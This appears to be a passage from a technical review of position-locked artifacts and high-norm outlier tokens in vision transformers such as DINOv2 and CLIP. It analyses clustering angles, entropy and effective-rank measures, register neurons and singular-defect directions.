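Yang and colleagues give three reasons for tracing the artifacts to the position vectors:

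- When they fed DINOv2 an input of zeros in place of an image, so that only the position vectors distinguished one token from another, the output had a pattern similar to the artifacts in real images.
- A DINOv2 model trained without position vectors had no such artifacts.
- In a video, the artifacts stayed at about the same places while the scene changed.

The comparison with the model trained without position vectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model cannot produce a pattern tied to position, whatever causes the artifacts in other models. It has no information about where a patch is, so swapping two patches just swaps their outputs. The test with zeros has a similar limit, because any pattern it produces has to come from the position vectors. It is still informative because the pattern resembles the artifacts in real images. The video is the most direct evidence that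 the pattern stays in place.

They also measured how strongly the features depend on position, using the maximal information coefficient, a score for any kind of association between two quantities. For each model, they took the feature coordinate most strongly associated with position across 100 images.

| Model | Content term $f$ | Original features | Artifact term $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
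| DeiT-III | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The content term has the lowest score in every row, as expected if the method works. The evidence is strong for DINOv2 but weak for CLIP, where all three scores are low even though the artifacts are visible. In DeiT-III, the artifact term depends on position slightly less than the original features do.

Yang and colleagues found position-locked artifacts in Small and Base models, where the norms were not extreme. They argued that this conflicts with the 2023 finding by Darcet and colleagues that only large models are affected, but the two results are compatible because Darcet and colleagues counted high-norm tokens. Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments used Base models, and DINOv2-Base has clear position-locked artifacts but no outlier tokens.

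Position-locked artifacts form a grid-like pattern across the feature map and appear in almost every layer, as smooth variation in the early layers and finer patterns in the later ones. Outlier tokens, by contrast, make up about 2% of the patches, first appear partway through the network, and vary in position from image to image. Sun and colleagues likewise found massive activations at different patches in each of four images, in both CLIP-Large and DINOv2-Large.

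Shifting the image by a few patches should therefore distinguish position-locked artifacts from outliers. A position-locked artifact would stay at the same place in the frame, while an outlier would tend to follow its patch of sky or move to another plain patch. The test would be imperfect because the stripes show that position affects outliers too. For the same reason, outliers do not fit neatly into the three-part sum. A patch that is an outlier in only some crops matches neither a fixed content nor a fixed position, so it would fall mostly into the remainder $h$.

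The artifacts are common but vary in strength. They are clear in DINOv2, DeiT-III, CLIP and EVA-02, which learned from CLIP's features and may have inherited the artifacts from it. They are weak in DINO and in MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. Weak artifacts also remain in DINOv2 models trained with registers, even though the patch tokens no longer have outlier norms.

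## How clustering and entropy are measured

Outlier tokens appear at different patches in different images, but they point in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues measured this in 2024 on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model. They compared tokens by the angle between them, which doesn't depend on the norms. In the table below, only the angles were measured. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming every outlier has the average outlier norm of 434.0 and every other token has the average of 57.6. For the last column, all tokens are rescaled to a norm of about 39, which is what layer normalisation gives them in this model.

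| Tokens compared | Mean angle | Cosine | Distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in one image | 3.1° | 0.999 | 23 | 2.1 |
| Average outliers of two images | 5.5° | 0.995 | 42 | 3.8 |
| All patch tokens in one image | 72.8° | 0.30 | 68 | 47 |

Whether the outliers form a tight cluster therefore depends on the measure. A clustering method that used plain distances would separate outliers from ordinary tokens, because every outlier is at least 376 units from any ordinary token, but the outliers wouldn't be especially close to each other by that measure. They are close only in direction, or in distance once all tokens are scaled to the same norm.

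Standard methods can detect the separation. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports about two or three tokens with massive activations per image. It uses spectral clustering, which groups tokens by their pairwise similarity, to identify sink tokens in CLIP-Large and DINOv2-Large.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, who also wrote *SINDER*, later repeated the measurement on language models. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), they report a mean angle of 3.1 degrees between high-norm tokens in LLaMA2-7B. This matches the DINOv2 figure, but it covers tokens from different layers as well as different texts. They note that the shared direction in DINOv2 changes from layer to layer, so a DINOv2 average over several layers would be larger than 3.1 degrees.

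Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) report one similar result from another vision model in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*. They wanted to store a network's internal values in fewer bits, which large outliers make difficult. In the Base-size SigLIP model, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 (an angle of about 27 degrees) between outlier tokens of different images and 0.26 (about 75 degrees) between ordinary tokens. The outlier cluster looks much looser than in DINOv2, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because Kim and colleagues took their vectors from inside an MLP rather than from the residual stream, and chose the tokens with the largest single coordinate rather than the largest norm.

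### The coordinates behind the shared direction

A high cosine similarity has a simple reading. Suppose two tokens have the same component $m$, and each also has its own remainder of norm $r$, at right angles to $m$ and to the other remainder. Then the angle $\theta$ between the tokens satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + r^2}$$

so the cosine equals the part of the squared norm that the tokens have in common. This would be 89% in SigLIP and 99.5% for the average outliers of two images in DINOv2. Kim and colleagues explain their result by very large values that fall on the same coordinates in different outliers.

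The angles alone can't show that the shared component is concentrated in a few coordinates, because they would be the same if it were spread evenly over all 1,536 coordinates of the largest DINOv2 model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues looked at the coordinates directly in three Large models. Near the end of CLIP-Large and DINOv2-Large, each image had fewer than four "massive activations", which were far larger than all the others. They occurred at fixed coordinates, and their values stayed close to their averages across 1,000 images. Vectors dominated by nearly the same values at the same few coordinates point in nearly the same direction, so massive activations would be enough to explain the clustering in these two models.

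It is less certain that they explain the angles from *SINDER*, because those come from the giant model, whereas Sun and colleagues examined the Large one. The third model in their comparison, MAE-Large, had no massive activations. Its coordinate 927 was large in every token, which makes that coordinate a channel outlier.

In language models, such a pattern can hold a direction steady even when the size of the activations varies. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the affected coordinates grow large together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. In Llama 2 7B, the affected tokens pointed in varied directions before the block that produces the massive activations and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

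### Three entropies

Researchers use the word "entropy" for at least three different measurements of a transformer. All of them start from a list of $n$ shares that add up to 1, and apply the same formula:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if one share is 1, and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if all $n$ shares are equal. The exponential $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. The three measurements differ in what the shares describe.

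| Entropy of | Shares | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| An attention row | $a_{ij}$, the attention that token $i$ gives to each token $j$ | Token $i$ attends to few tokens |
| One token's coordinates | $x_k^2 / \lVert x \rVert^2$ | A few coordinates hold most of the squared norm |
| A token set's spectrum | $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_m \sigma_m^2$ | The tokens lie along few directions |

The tokens form the rows of a matrix $X$. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest by the tokens' total squared norm along each. This total is $\sigma_1^2$ for the first direction, $\sigma_2^2$ for the second, and so on. The exponential of the entropy of this spectrum is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the tokens use.

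Coordinate entropy can be at its maximum while the entropy of the spectrum is 0, and vice versa. The first case occurs when every token in a set is the same vector with equal coordinates. The reverse occurs when all tokens have the same norm and each has a single non-zero coordinate, in a different position for each token. The spectrum then has the highest entropy possible for that number of tokens.

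Coordinate entropy is the measure that reveals massive activations. In a token with 1,023 coordinates of size 2 and one of size 150, the large coordinate holds 85% of the squared norm, and $e^H$ is about 4.5. A token with 1,024 coordinates of size 14 has a much higher norm, but its $e^H$ is 1,024. The available measurements of this kind come from language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a close relative of this entropy, the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 when a single coordinate holds all of the squared norm. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the first token and the others on this measure was widest in the layer where massive activations first appear.

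Attention entropy is a poor detector of sinks. If a patch gives 30% of its attention to a sink and divides the rest equally among 255 other patches, its attention row still has 81% of the maximum entropy. Low entropy does not prove that a sink exists either, because a patch that attends only to itself has an entropy of 0.

This makes published averages hard to interpret. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) gives two attention entropies for DINOv2. Computing the entropy of each head and then averaging gives 0.8841, while averaging the heads' attention first gives 0.9265. Both numbers appear to be fractions of the maximum entropy. The increase means the heads attend to partly different places. Neither number separates outlier tokens from the rest, and strong sinks could exist at either value.

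### A worked spectrum

How much can a few outliers change the spectrum? Consider an invented set of 1,000 tokens with the average norms from *SINDER*. Let 24 of them be outliers, close to the 2.37% that Darcet and colleagues measured. The outliers' share of the total squared norm is

$$p = \frac{24 \times 434^2}{24 \times 434^2 + 976 \times 57.6^2} \approx \frac{4.52 \text{ million}}{7.76 \text{ million}} \approx 0.58$$

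So 2.4% of the tokens hold 58% of the squared norm. Now let all the outliers share one direction, and let the other tokens spread evenly over $K = 100$ directions at right angles to it. The ordinary tokens alone have an effective rank of 100. With the outliers included, it is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-p \ln p - (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{K}\right) \approx 13.5$$

The set has gained a direction, but its effective rank has fallen by almost seven eighths. The 100 directions remain and the ordinary tokens haven't changed. The outliers only make those directions a smaller part of the total.

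One hundred directions is on the high side, since published effective ranks for the patch tokens of single images are often below 20. With 14 directions, the effective rank would fall to about 6.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this effect. Let $M$ be the squared norm of one long token, $R$ the total squared norm of all the others, and $\alpha$ the part of $R$ that lies along the long token's direction. Then

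$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the fact that no direction has more of the tokens' squared norm along it than the first singular direction. So $\sigma_1^2$ is at least the amount along the long token, which is $M + \alpha R$. If the first direction has a large share, little is left for the others, which limits the entropy. In the invented set, this limits the effective rank to about 35, even if the 976 ordinary tokens all pointed in different directions.

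In the language models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the norm of the first token jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so $M$ alone is enough for the inequality to imply compression. An outlier in DINOv2 has only 7.5 times the norm of an ordinary token, which gives it the squared norm of about 57 ordinary tokens. A single outlier among 1,000 tokens would therefore hold less than 6% of the total squared norm. The compression in the example comes mostly from $\alpha$, because the other 23 outliers point in the same direction.

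The result also depends on which formula turns the spectrum into a number of directions. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026), a study of DINOv3, uses the name "effective rank" for the participation ratio,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

which is 2.9 for the invented set, not 13.5. The stable rank, $1/p_1$, considers only the largest share and gives 1.7. Some definitions normalise the singular values without squaring them, which gives 86. All four formulas would give 100 for the ordinary tokens alone. Comparing effective ranks from different papers is therefore meaningless unless the papers use the same formula.

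### Centring and normalising

Many studies transform the tokens before computing a spectrum or a similarity. Centring subtracts the set's average token from every token. Normalising divides each token by its own norm. The table shows how each transformation changes the invented set, assuming the ordinary tokens average to zero.

| Treatment | Share of the outlier direction | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
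|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Centring | 58% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Normalising | 2.4% | 100.3 | 99.0 | 41.7 |

Centring has almost no effect, because the outliers are too few to dominate the mean. The mean token has a component of about 10 along the outlier direction, so subtracting it shortens each outlier only from 434 to 424. Normalising has a much larger effect because it gives every token equal weight, which leaves the outlier direction with only 2.4% of the total. A study that normalises its tokens first will therefore find almost no compression from outliers, even if they dominate the unnormalised spectrum.

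Centring matters when all tokens share a component, such as coordinate 927 in MAE-Large. The 72.8-degree angle between DINOv2's patch tokens also suggests a shared component, since unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. If the tokens are normalised and their average cosine is about 0.30, the average token accounts for about 30% of the squared norm, which centring removes. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) computed token similarity with and without centring in Small, Base and Large models. Without centring, similarities were high in most layers, and this shared baseline hid how the tokens changed with depth.

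The same distinction applies to what attention adds to the tokens. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) computed the stable rank of attention outputs in the giant DINOv2. For a group of sinks in the deeper layers, it was close to 1, which means that the head adds multiples of nearly the same vector to all tokens. They point out that a low-rank update does not imply low-rank tokens. If a head adds exactly the same vector to every token, the uncentred spectrum changes, but the differences between tokens, and therefore the centred spectrum, stay the same.

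### Published measurements

The most detailed entropy measurements in vision transformers cover all patch tokens together. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, computed effective rank from the dot products between all pairs of patches in an image. The eigenvalues of that table are the squared singular values, so their measure agrees with the definition above. Their medians for the last layer were:

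| Model | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 13.5 | 20.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 8.7 | 13.9 |
| DINOv3 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

The corresponding entropies are 2.61 for DINOv2-Small and 2.16 for the version with registers. This drop is compatible with the worked example, in which removing the outliers would raise the effective rank. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2-Small or DINOv2-Base, so the registers had none to remove. Parodi and colleagues also took the tokens after the final layer normalisation, which would have hidden most of the effect of any outliers.

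They think registers take over computation about the whole image, so the patch tokens need fewer directions. But at layer 6 of the Small models, one of the earlier layers, the effective rank was higher with registers (41.7) than without (32.3).

A model with a low effective rank can still perform well. DINOv3-Small has the lowest effective rank of the three Small models but the best segmentation score, 78.5 mIoU compared with 70.8 for DINOv2-Small. Parodi and colleagues say they can't attribute its low rank to a single cause, because DINOv3 also differs in patch size, position encoding and training. Another possible cause is channel outliers, a few coordinates that are large in every patch, which would lower an uncentred effective rank. The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 has them, and the Small model may too.

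None of these figures isolates the outlier tokens. The closest vision results are the angles from *SINDER*, the cosine similarities from SigLIP and the stable ranks from the giant DINOv2, none of which is an entropy. A direct test that needs little compute would be to measure the effective rank of the giant DINOv2's patch tokens before the final normalisation, with and without the outliers.

Direct evidence that a few extreme tokens lower the entropy comes from language models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked six models layer by layer and found an average correlation of −0.9 between changes in the first token's norm and changes in the spectral entropy. They then removed one MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, which kept that token's norm within twice that of the other tokens and eliminated the attention sink. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 of its maximum, compared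 with a drop to 0.02 in the intact model. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) also reports near-zero entropy in the middle layers of an ordinary language model.

The intervention is good evidence of causation, but only for a token with an enormous norm. The drop should be smaller in a vision transformer, where outlier norms are several times the normal value rather than thousands of times.

### What a tight cluster rules out

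Practically all pairs of random directions in 1,536 dimensions are between 80 and 100 degrees apart, so random noise can't produce angles of 3 degrees. Whatever makes a token an outlier in DINOv2 must also push it in a particular direction. Wang and colleagues trace that direction to the network's weights.

Tight clustering is what one would expect if outliers did not depend on the image. A network that added the same vector to a few plain patches in every photograph would produce a perfect cluster, with angles of 0 degrees. Wang and colleagues concluded from the 5.5 degrees between images that outliers do not depend on the input, but this is reasonable only for the component that all outliers share.

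In fact, comparing their two angles suggests that the image does matter. Suppose that it didn't, and that each outlier were the shared direction plus a random deviation of its own. Averaging several outliers would then cancel part of the deviations, so the averages of two images should be closer together than two single outliers are. With six outliers per image, the expected angle is about

$$\frac{3.1^\circ}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.3^\circ$$

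The measured angle is 5.5 degrees. Outliers in the same image seem to deviate from the shared direction in a similar way, which differs from image to image. Under this simple model, about three quarters of the variation in direction is between images.

This estimate is a mean angle, so it is sensitive to extreme cases. If the average outliers of about 4% of the images were 60 degrees away from the rest, that alone would produce a gap of the same size. Wang and colleagues extracted the outlier directions by hand, which makes gross errors less likely but doesn't rule out unusual images. The variation between images could also reflect something trivial, such as the number of outliers in each. Identifying what the variation encodes requires a probe or an intervention, because angles can't show it.

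### Two-dimensional plots

Some researchers look for clusters by eye in UMAP plots. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges all the points on a plane so that neighbours stay together as much as possible. Ordinary patch tokens are typically around 70 degrees from one another, but at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, so a plot of hundreds of tokens must distort most of the distances.

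UMAP also rescales distances separately around each point, so that points in dense and sparse regions have similar neighbourhoods. The plot therefore doesn't show how tightly outlier tokens cluster, which is the property being measured. A group whose tokens are 3 degrees apart and one whose tokens are 70 degrees apart can appear as patches of similar size. The gaps between groups are also unreliable, and some settings produce clumps in data that has none.

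*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* bases part of its argument on such plots. The points represent features rather than tokens. These features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each token as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper uses separate autoencoders trained on register tokens and on supposed outliers, and reports that the register features group by object category and the outlier features by texture and background. Separately trained autoencoders could learn different features for reasons unrelated to the tokens' roles, such as different numbers of training examples.

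As a check, the study moved the activations into CLIP's representation space and found a similar arrangement. This tests whether the captions for the features depended on the model that wrote them. The second plot was also made with UMAP, so it can't show whether UMAP created the groups. The paper describes these plots as useful for exploration and says they don't establish a complete account of the mechanism.

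A fairer test would measure the groups before any projection, for instance by comparing angles within and between them. It would also include the same plot for an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary tokens. If those tokens formed similar groups, the pattern would not be specific to outliers.

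## The neurons and weights that produce outlier tokens

Two studies have traced the extra length of outlier tokens to its source. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found a small set of MLP neurons, called register neurons, that control where outliers appear. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had shown that the weights of the largest DINOv2 model are enough to predict the direction of its outliers.

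### Register neurons

An MLP block computes one activation per neuron and then adds up the neurons' output vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_n a_n(x)\, d_n$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for token $x$. The output vector $d_n$ is a column of the MLP's last weight matrix, so it is the same for every patch of every image. A neuron greatly increases a token's norm only if its activation times the norm of $d_n$ is large.

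The norm of outlier tokens jumps at the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP-Base and layer 17 in DINOv2-Large, counting from 0. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers compared that MLP's activations for the highest-norm patch and a random ordinary patch in each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Fewer than 10 of the 3,072 neurons in OpenCLIP-Base's MLP and fewer than 25 of the 4,096 in DINOv2-Large's were consistently very active on the outlier, well under 1% in each case. In the published examples, these neurons are active at all of an image's outliers, not just the largest.

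In both models, the largest attention weight that the CLS token gives to any patch rises in the layers just after the jump. Fesser and colleagues saw a similar order in DINOv2-Large, the giant DINOv2 and OpenCLIP-Large, where the CLS token is the main attention sink in early layers and patches become the main sinks in deeper ones.

A short algorithm finds register neurons automatically:

1. Run the model on $M$ images and mark the set $O_i$ of outlier patches in each image $i$, using a fixed cutoff on the norm.
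2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average the activation over the outlier patches of each image, and then over the images.
3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages.

The score of neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|} \sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i, p)$$

For OpenCLIP-Base, the researchers searched layers 0 to 5 and kept 10 of about 18,000 neurons. For DINOv2-Large, they searched layers 0 to 17 and kept 45 of about 74,000.

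This score is fairly crude. It does not compare a neuron's activation on outliers with its activation on other patches, so a neuron that is very active everywhere would also get a high score. It also leaves out the length of $d_n$. A high score therefore only suggests that a neuron helps produce outliers, and the evidence that these neurons do so comes from changing their activations.

### Moving an outlier

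The researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a randomly chosen patch, set the neuron to zero at all other patches, and let the rest of the network run normally. At the output, the chosen patch had a high norm and drew strong attention from the CLS token, while the other patches had low norms and drew little attention. This worked in OpenCLIP-Base and DINOv2-Large.

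The OpenCLIP result is more informative than the DINOv2-Large result. The edited OpenCLIP neurons are all in layers 0 to 5, but the norm jumps in layer 6, which the researchers did not edit. The layer 6 neurons changed their activations in response to the edits, so the early neurons mark a position and a later MLP produces most of the increase in norm. In DINOv2-Large, the search included layer 17, where the jump occurs. Copying those activations to another patch partly amounts to adding the high-norm vector there directly, so it is less surprising that the high norm moved, though the shift in CLS attention is still informative.

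Two controls in OpenCLIP-Base tested whether random neurons could also produce an outlier at a chosen patch. In the first, the researchers chose the same number of random neurons in each layer and copied each neuron's highest activation to the patch. In the second, they gave the random neurons the highest activations of the register neurons. The patch's norm stayed low in both controls, so high activations alone are not enough, and the output vectors $d_n$ must matter.

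The weights support this. The output vectors of four register neurons from layer 5 have large entries at the same coordinates, such as 408 and 579, while those of random neurons do not. A stricter control would use neurons with equally long output vectors pointing in other directions. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length.

The researchers also used the method against typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes CLIP misclassify it. Moving the outliers onto the word reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%). This required changing about 0.02% of the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP, a third model where relocation works.

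### Singular defects

Outlier tokens in different images point in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the direction comes from the network rather than the image. To compute this direction from the weights, Wang and colleagues replaced each layer of the giant DINOv2 with a linear approximation.

They assumed that the input is a single token $x$. Without its division by the standard deviation, layer normalisation becomes $A_1A_0x + b_1$, where $A_1$ is a diagonal matrix of gains and $A_0$ subtracts the mean:

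$$A_0 = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Attention also becomes simple, because a single token can only attend to itself and the softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1. The queries and keys drop out, leaving the value matrix $A_2$ and the output matrix $A_3$. DINOv2 then multiplies each coordinate of the block's output by a learned factor, which gives another diagonal matrix, $A_4$. Ignoring constant terms, the attention block adds

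$$Ax, \qquad A = A_4A_3A_2A_1A_0$$

The MLP is harder to approximate because the giant DINOv2 uses a gated version, which multiplies two sets of numbers together:

$$\mathrm{silu}(W_1x + h_1) \odot (W_2x + h_2), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The researchers passed 100,000 random inputs through this step and found the matrix that best reproduced its outputs by least squares. Combined with the MLP's other matrices, this gives a single matrix $C$. One layer is then approximately

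$$x \mapsto Ex + f, \qquad E = (I + C)(I + A)$$

where $f$ collects the constant terms. The identity matrices come from the residual stream. Multiplying the matrices of layers 0 to $i$ gives the linear effect of the network so far:

$$G_i = E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0$$

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits its action into independent channels:

$$G_i x = \sum_j \sigma_j\, (v_j \cdot x)\, u_j$$

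Channel $j$ takes the component of $x$ along the input direction $v_j$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_j$. The singular defect direction of layer $i$ is $u_1$, the left singular vector with the largest singular value. Its sign does not matter here.

Wang and colleagues got the idea from the power method, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix. Almost any starting vector turns towards that eigenvector, and it keeps getting longer if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. A transformer uses a different matrix in each layer, so the analogy isn't exact. But if one channel of the product of these matrices is much stronger than the rest, tokens with different starting vectors can still end up pointing along $u_1$.

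The linear model applies the same matrix to every patch, so any difference between outliers and ordinary tokens must come from the input. Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 50 and all other singular values are 1. A random token of length 1 in 1,536 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.026 along $v_1$. The matrix maps it to a vector of length 1.6, about 38 degrees from $u_1$. A token of the same length with a component of 0.3 along $v_1$ maps to a vector of length 15, less than 4 degrees from $u_1$. The weights set the direction that long tokens share, which is the only part the 2024 study tested. A token's component along $v_1$ determines whether it becomes long.

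### How well the predicted direction fits

For comparison, the researchers averaged the hand-extracted outlier directions of 500 images for each layer from 15 onwards. They compared this measured direction with four predictions:

| Matrix used for the prediction | Fit with the measured direction |
|---|---|
| $I + A$, one attention block | Below 40° after layer 19 |
| $I + C$, one MLP block | Similar to one attention block |
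| $E$, one whole layer | Similar to one attention block |
| $G_i$, all layers so far | Better in layers 15 to 19, very close after layer 20 |

An angle of 40 degrees is far below the roughly 90 degrees expected by chance, but $u_1$ would still account for only 59% of the squared length. Combining the layers makes the prediction accurate. In an example image, the outliers are separated from the other patch tokens when plotted by their angle to $u_1$, but not when plotted by their angle to a random direction.

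The close fit after layer 20 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the layers are not independent tests. A vector that enters the residual stream stays there and keeps affecting the product $G_i$. If the prediction is right at layer 20, it will probably still be right at layer 21 even if layer 21 does nothing to the outliers. In their 2025 work on language models, Wang and colleagues gave a related warning that the combined directions can be misleading about how much the intermediate layers contribute.

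The 2024 study also capped the singular values of all linear layers at 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3, which reduced the number of outliers and their norms. This is evidence that large singular values help cause outliers, but capping every layer changes much more than the outlier direction, and the lowest caps also damaged the image content of the features. The study's fine-tuning repair is gentler because it trains only the singular values. It mostly reduced them, with the largest changes in layers 5 to 25.

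### What the linear model leaves out

The singular-defect analysis assumes that a patch attends only to itself. This seems drastic, because a patch in a real image can attend to hundreds of tokens, but it may be more reasonable for future outliers than for other patches. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found that future outliers attend strongly to themselves and to the CLS token in layers 9 and 10 of CLIP-Large, before their norms become large. However, what each of these tokens received from itself pointed largely against its own vector, so this self-attention may even have held back the growth of its norm. The singular-defect analysis was also done on a different model, the giant DINOv2.

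**The non-linear MLP.** A simple case shows what a linear fit does to a gated MLP. If both inputs to a neuron equal the same number $z$, its activation is

$$z \cdot \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z^2}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For normally distributed $z$ with a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting straight line through the origin has a slope of about 0.56. At $z = 10$, the line gives 5.6 but the neuron gives almost exactly 100. At $z = -10$, the line gives −5.6 and the neuron nearly 0. The linear model greatly underestimates the response to a strong positive input and gives opposite inputs responses of equal size. It keeps the neuron's output vector, which may be why it can predict the direction of outliers but not their length.

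Evidence from vision-language models supports this reading. Ngnawé and colleagues used the full non-linear function to compute the input direction that triggers massive activations in these models. This direction almost perfectly matched the one from a simpler quadratic approximation, with cosine similarities of at least 0.999. The approximation's only failure was that it did not identify which of two opposite directions was the trigger.

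If a token's coordinates average roughly zero, layer normalisation divides an ordinary token of norm 57.6 by about 1.5 and an outlier of norm 434 by about 11. The linear model omits this division, so it overstates, by a factor of roughly 11, how strongly a block can change an outlier. It also predicts that a high-norm token keeps growing in proportion to its norm. In the real network, each block receives the token at a fixed norm, which limits how much the block can add.

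The linear model does keep the learned gains, which can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues found that in the layer of Qwen3-4B where massive activations first appear, the normalisation gains and the MLP together amplify the first token. The first token there is unusually concentrated on the coordinates with the largest gains.

### The same analysis in language models

In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, as the linear model assumes. Wang and colleagues used this property to repeat their analysis in 2025, mainly on LLaMA2-7B.

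Its long tokens keep the same direction across layers, unlike those in DINOv2. The researchers therefore predicted the direction from each layer separately. The predictions from the second and 31st layers were 6.05 and 2.93 degrees from the measured direction, but those from the layers in between were far off. The second layer's MLP raises the average norm of first tokens from 3.49 to 932.25. The 31st layer removes most of this length, and the layers in between leave the long tokens almost unchanged.

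They also tested the input side, which the DINOv2 study had left out. They fed the right singular vectors $v_j$ of the second layer's linearised MLP into the real MLP one at a time, and only the leading one produced a very long output. Just before the MLP, tokens in the first position had a component of about 1.5 along this vector. The same tokens had a much smaller component in the second position, where most of them do not become long.

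Almost any token gets this component through attention if it comes first in the text. Full stops and line breaks can get it without attention. When the researchers removed all attention blocks and fed in each vocabulary item separately, the vectors for these tokens still became long.

A leading singular vector shows what a layer amplifies, so layers that remove the extra length require a different calculation. If a layer adds $Rx$ to a long token $x$ and almost nothing is left, then $Rx \approx -x$, so $x$ is close to an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. The 31st layer of LLaMA2-7B has such an eigenvector close to the shared direction. The same calculation could help explain why the highest patch norm drops in the last layer of DINOv2-Large.

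### How the neurons and the weights fit together

The two accounts describe the same computation at different levels of detail. If $c_n$ is the input direction that best predicts the activation of neuron $n$, the linearised MLP is a sum over its neurons:

$$C \approx \sum_n d_n c_n^\top$$

If a few neurons have long output vectors pointing the same way and respond to similar inputs, they dominate the sum. The leading left singular vector of $C$ then points along their shared output direction, and the leading right singular vector points along the input that activates them. Register neurons would then determine which token becomes an outlier, and their output weights would set its direction.

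Sun and colleagues found this structure in Llama 2 7B in 2026. In the MLPs that create massive activations, each affected coordinate $k$ of the output follows roughly

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised token and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all affected coordinates, so a token that lines up with it activates all of them together. The weights show why. A few neurons have unusually large output entries at these coordinates, and each of them computes its two gated inputs from nearly parallel weight vectors.

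The output entries of OpenCLIP's register neurons look similar, but nobody has shown the full connection between register neurons and the singular defect direction in a vision transformer. The neuron experiments used OpenCLIP-Base, DINOv2-Large and CLIP-Large, while the singular-defect analysis used the giant DINOv2. Researchers could test the connection by adding up the output vectors of the register neurons in DINOv2-Large, weighted by their activations on outliers, and measuring the angle between the sum and the singular defect direction. A small angle would be strong evidence that both accounts describe the same mechanism.

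The findings agree less well on timing. Wang and colleagues describe the norms in DINOv2 as rising gradually from layer to layer, whereas the neuron study found a sudden jump in DINOv2-Large. Model size could explain the difference, since the gradual rise was found in the giant model. If many of that model's layers each add part of the vector, that would also explain why the shared direction changes with depth and why the prediction improves when it combines layers. The Large model may be closer to LLaMA2-7B, where one MLP adds most of the vector. Measuring whether the Large model's outliers keep the same direction after layer 17 would help settle this.

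MLP neurons seem to produce extreme activations efficiently, but they may not be necessary for them. Sun and colleagues trained language models with about 7 billion parameters, using different blocks in place of the usual MLP. The largest activation was 3,818 with a gated MLP and 3,369 with an ordinary one. It still reached 688 with a single linear layer and 637 when attention blocks replaced the MLPs, building up over several layers.

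### How a patch is selected

The relocation experiment shows that register neurons can turn a random patch into an outlier, but it does not explain why they normally activate on certain plain patches. Some neurons whose activity matches the later outliers are in layers before the norm jumps, so the selection of patches starts before the jump.

The most detailed evidence comes from CLIP-Large, where *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* switched off attention in selected layers. With attention off in layers 9 to 12, the MLPs of layers 11 and 12 still produced tokens with very high norms, but some of these were tokens that don't normally become outliers. With attention off only in layers 11 and 12, the usual tokens became outliers. The computation up to layer 8 therefore fixes a set of candidates, attention in layers 9 and 10 selects among them, and the MLPs of layers 11 and 12 cause most of the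 increase in norm.

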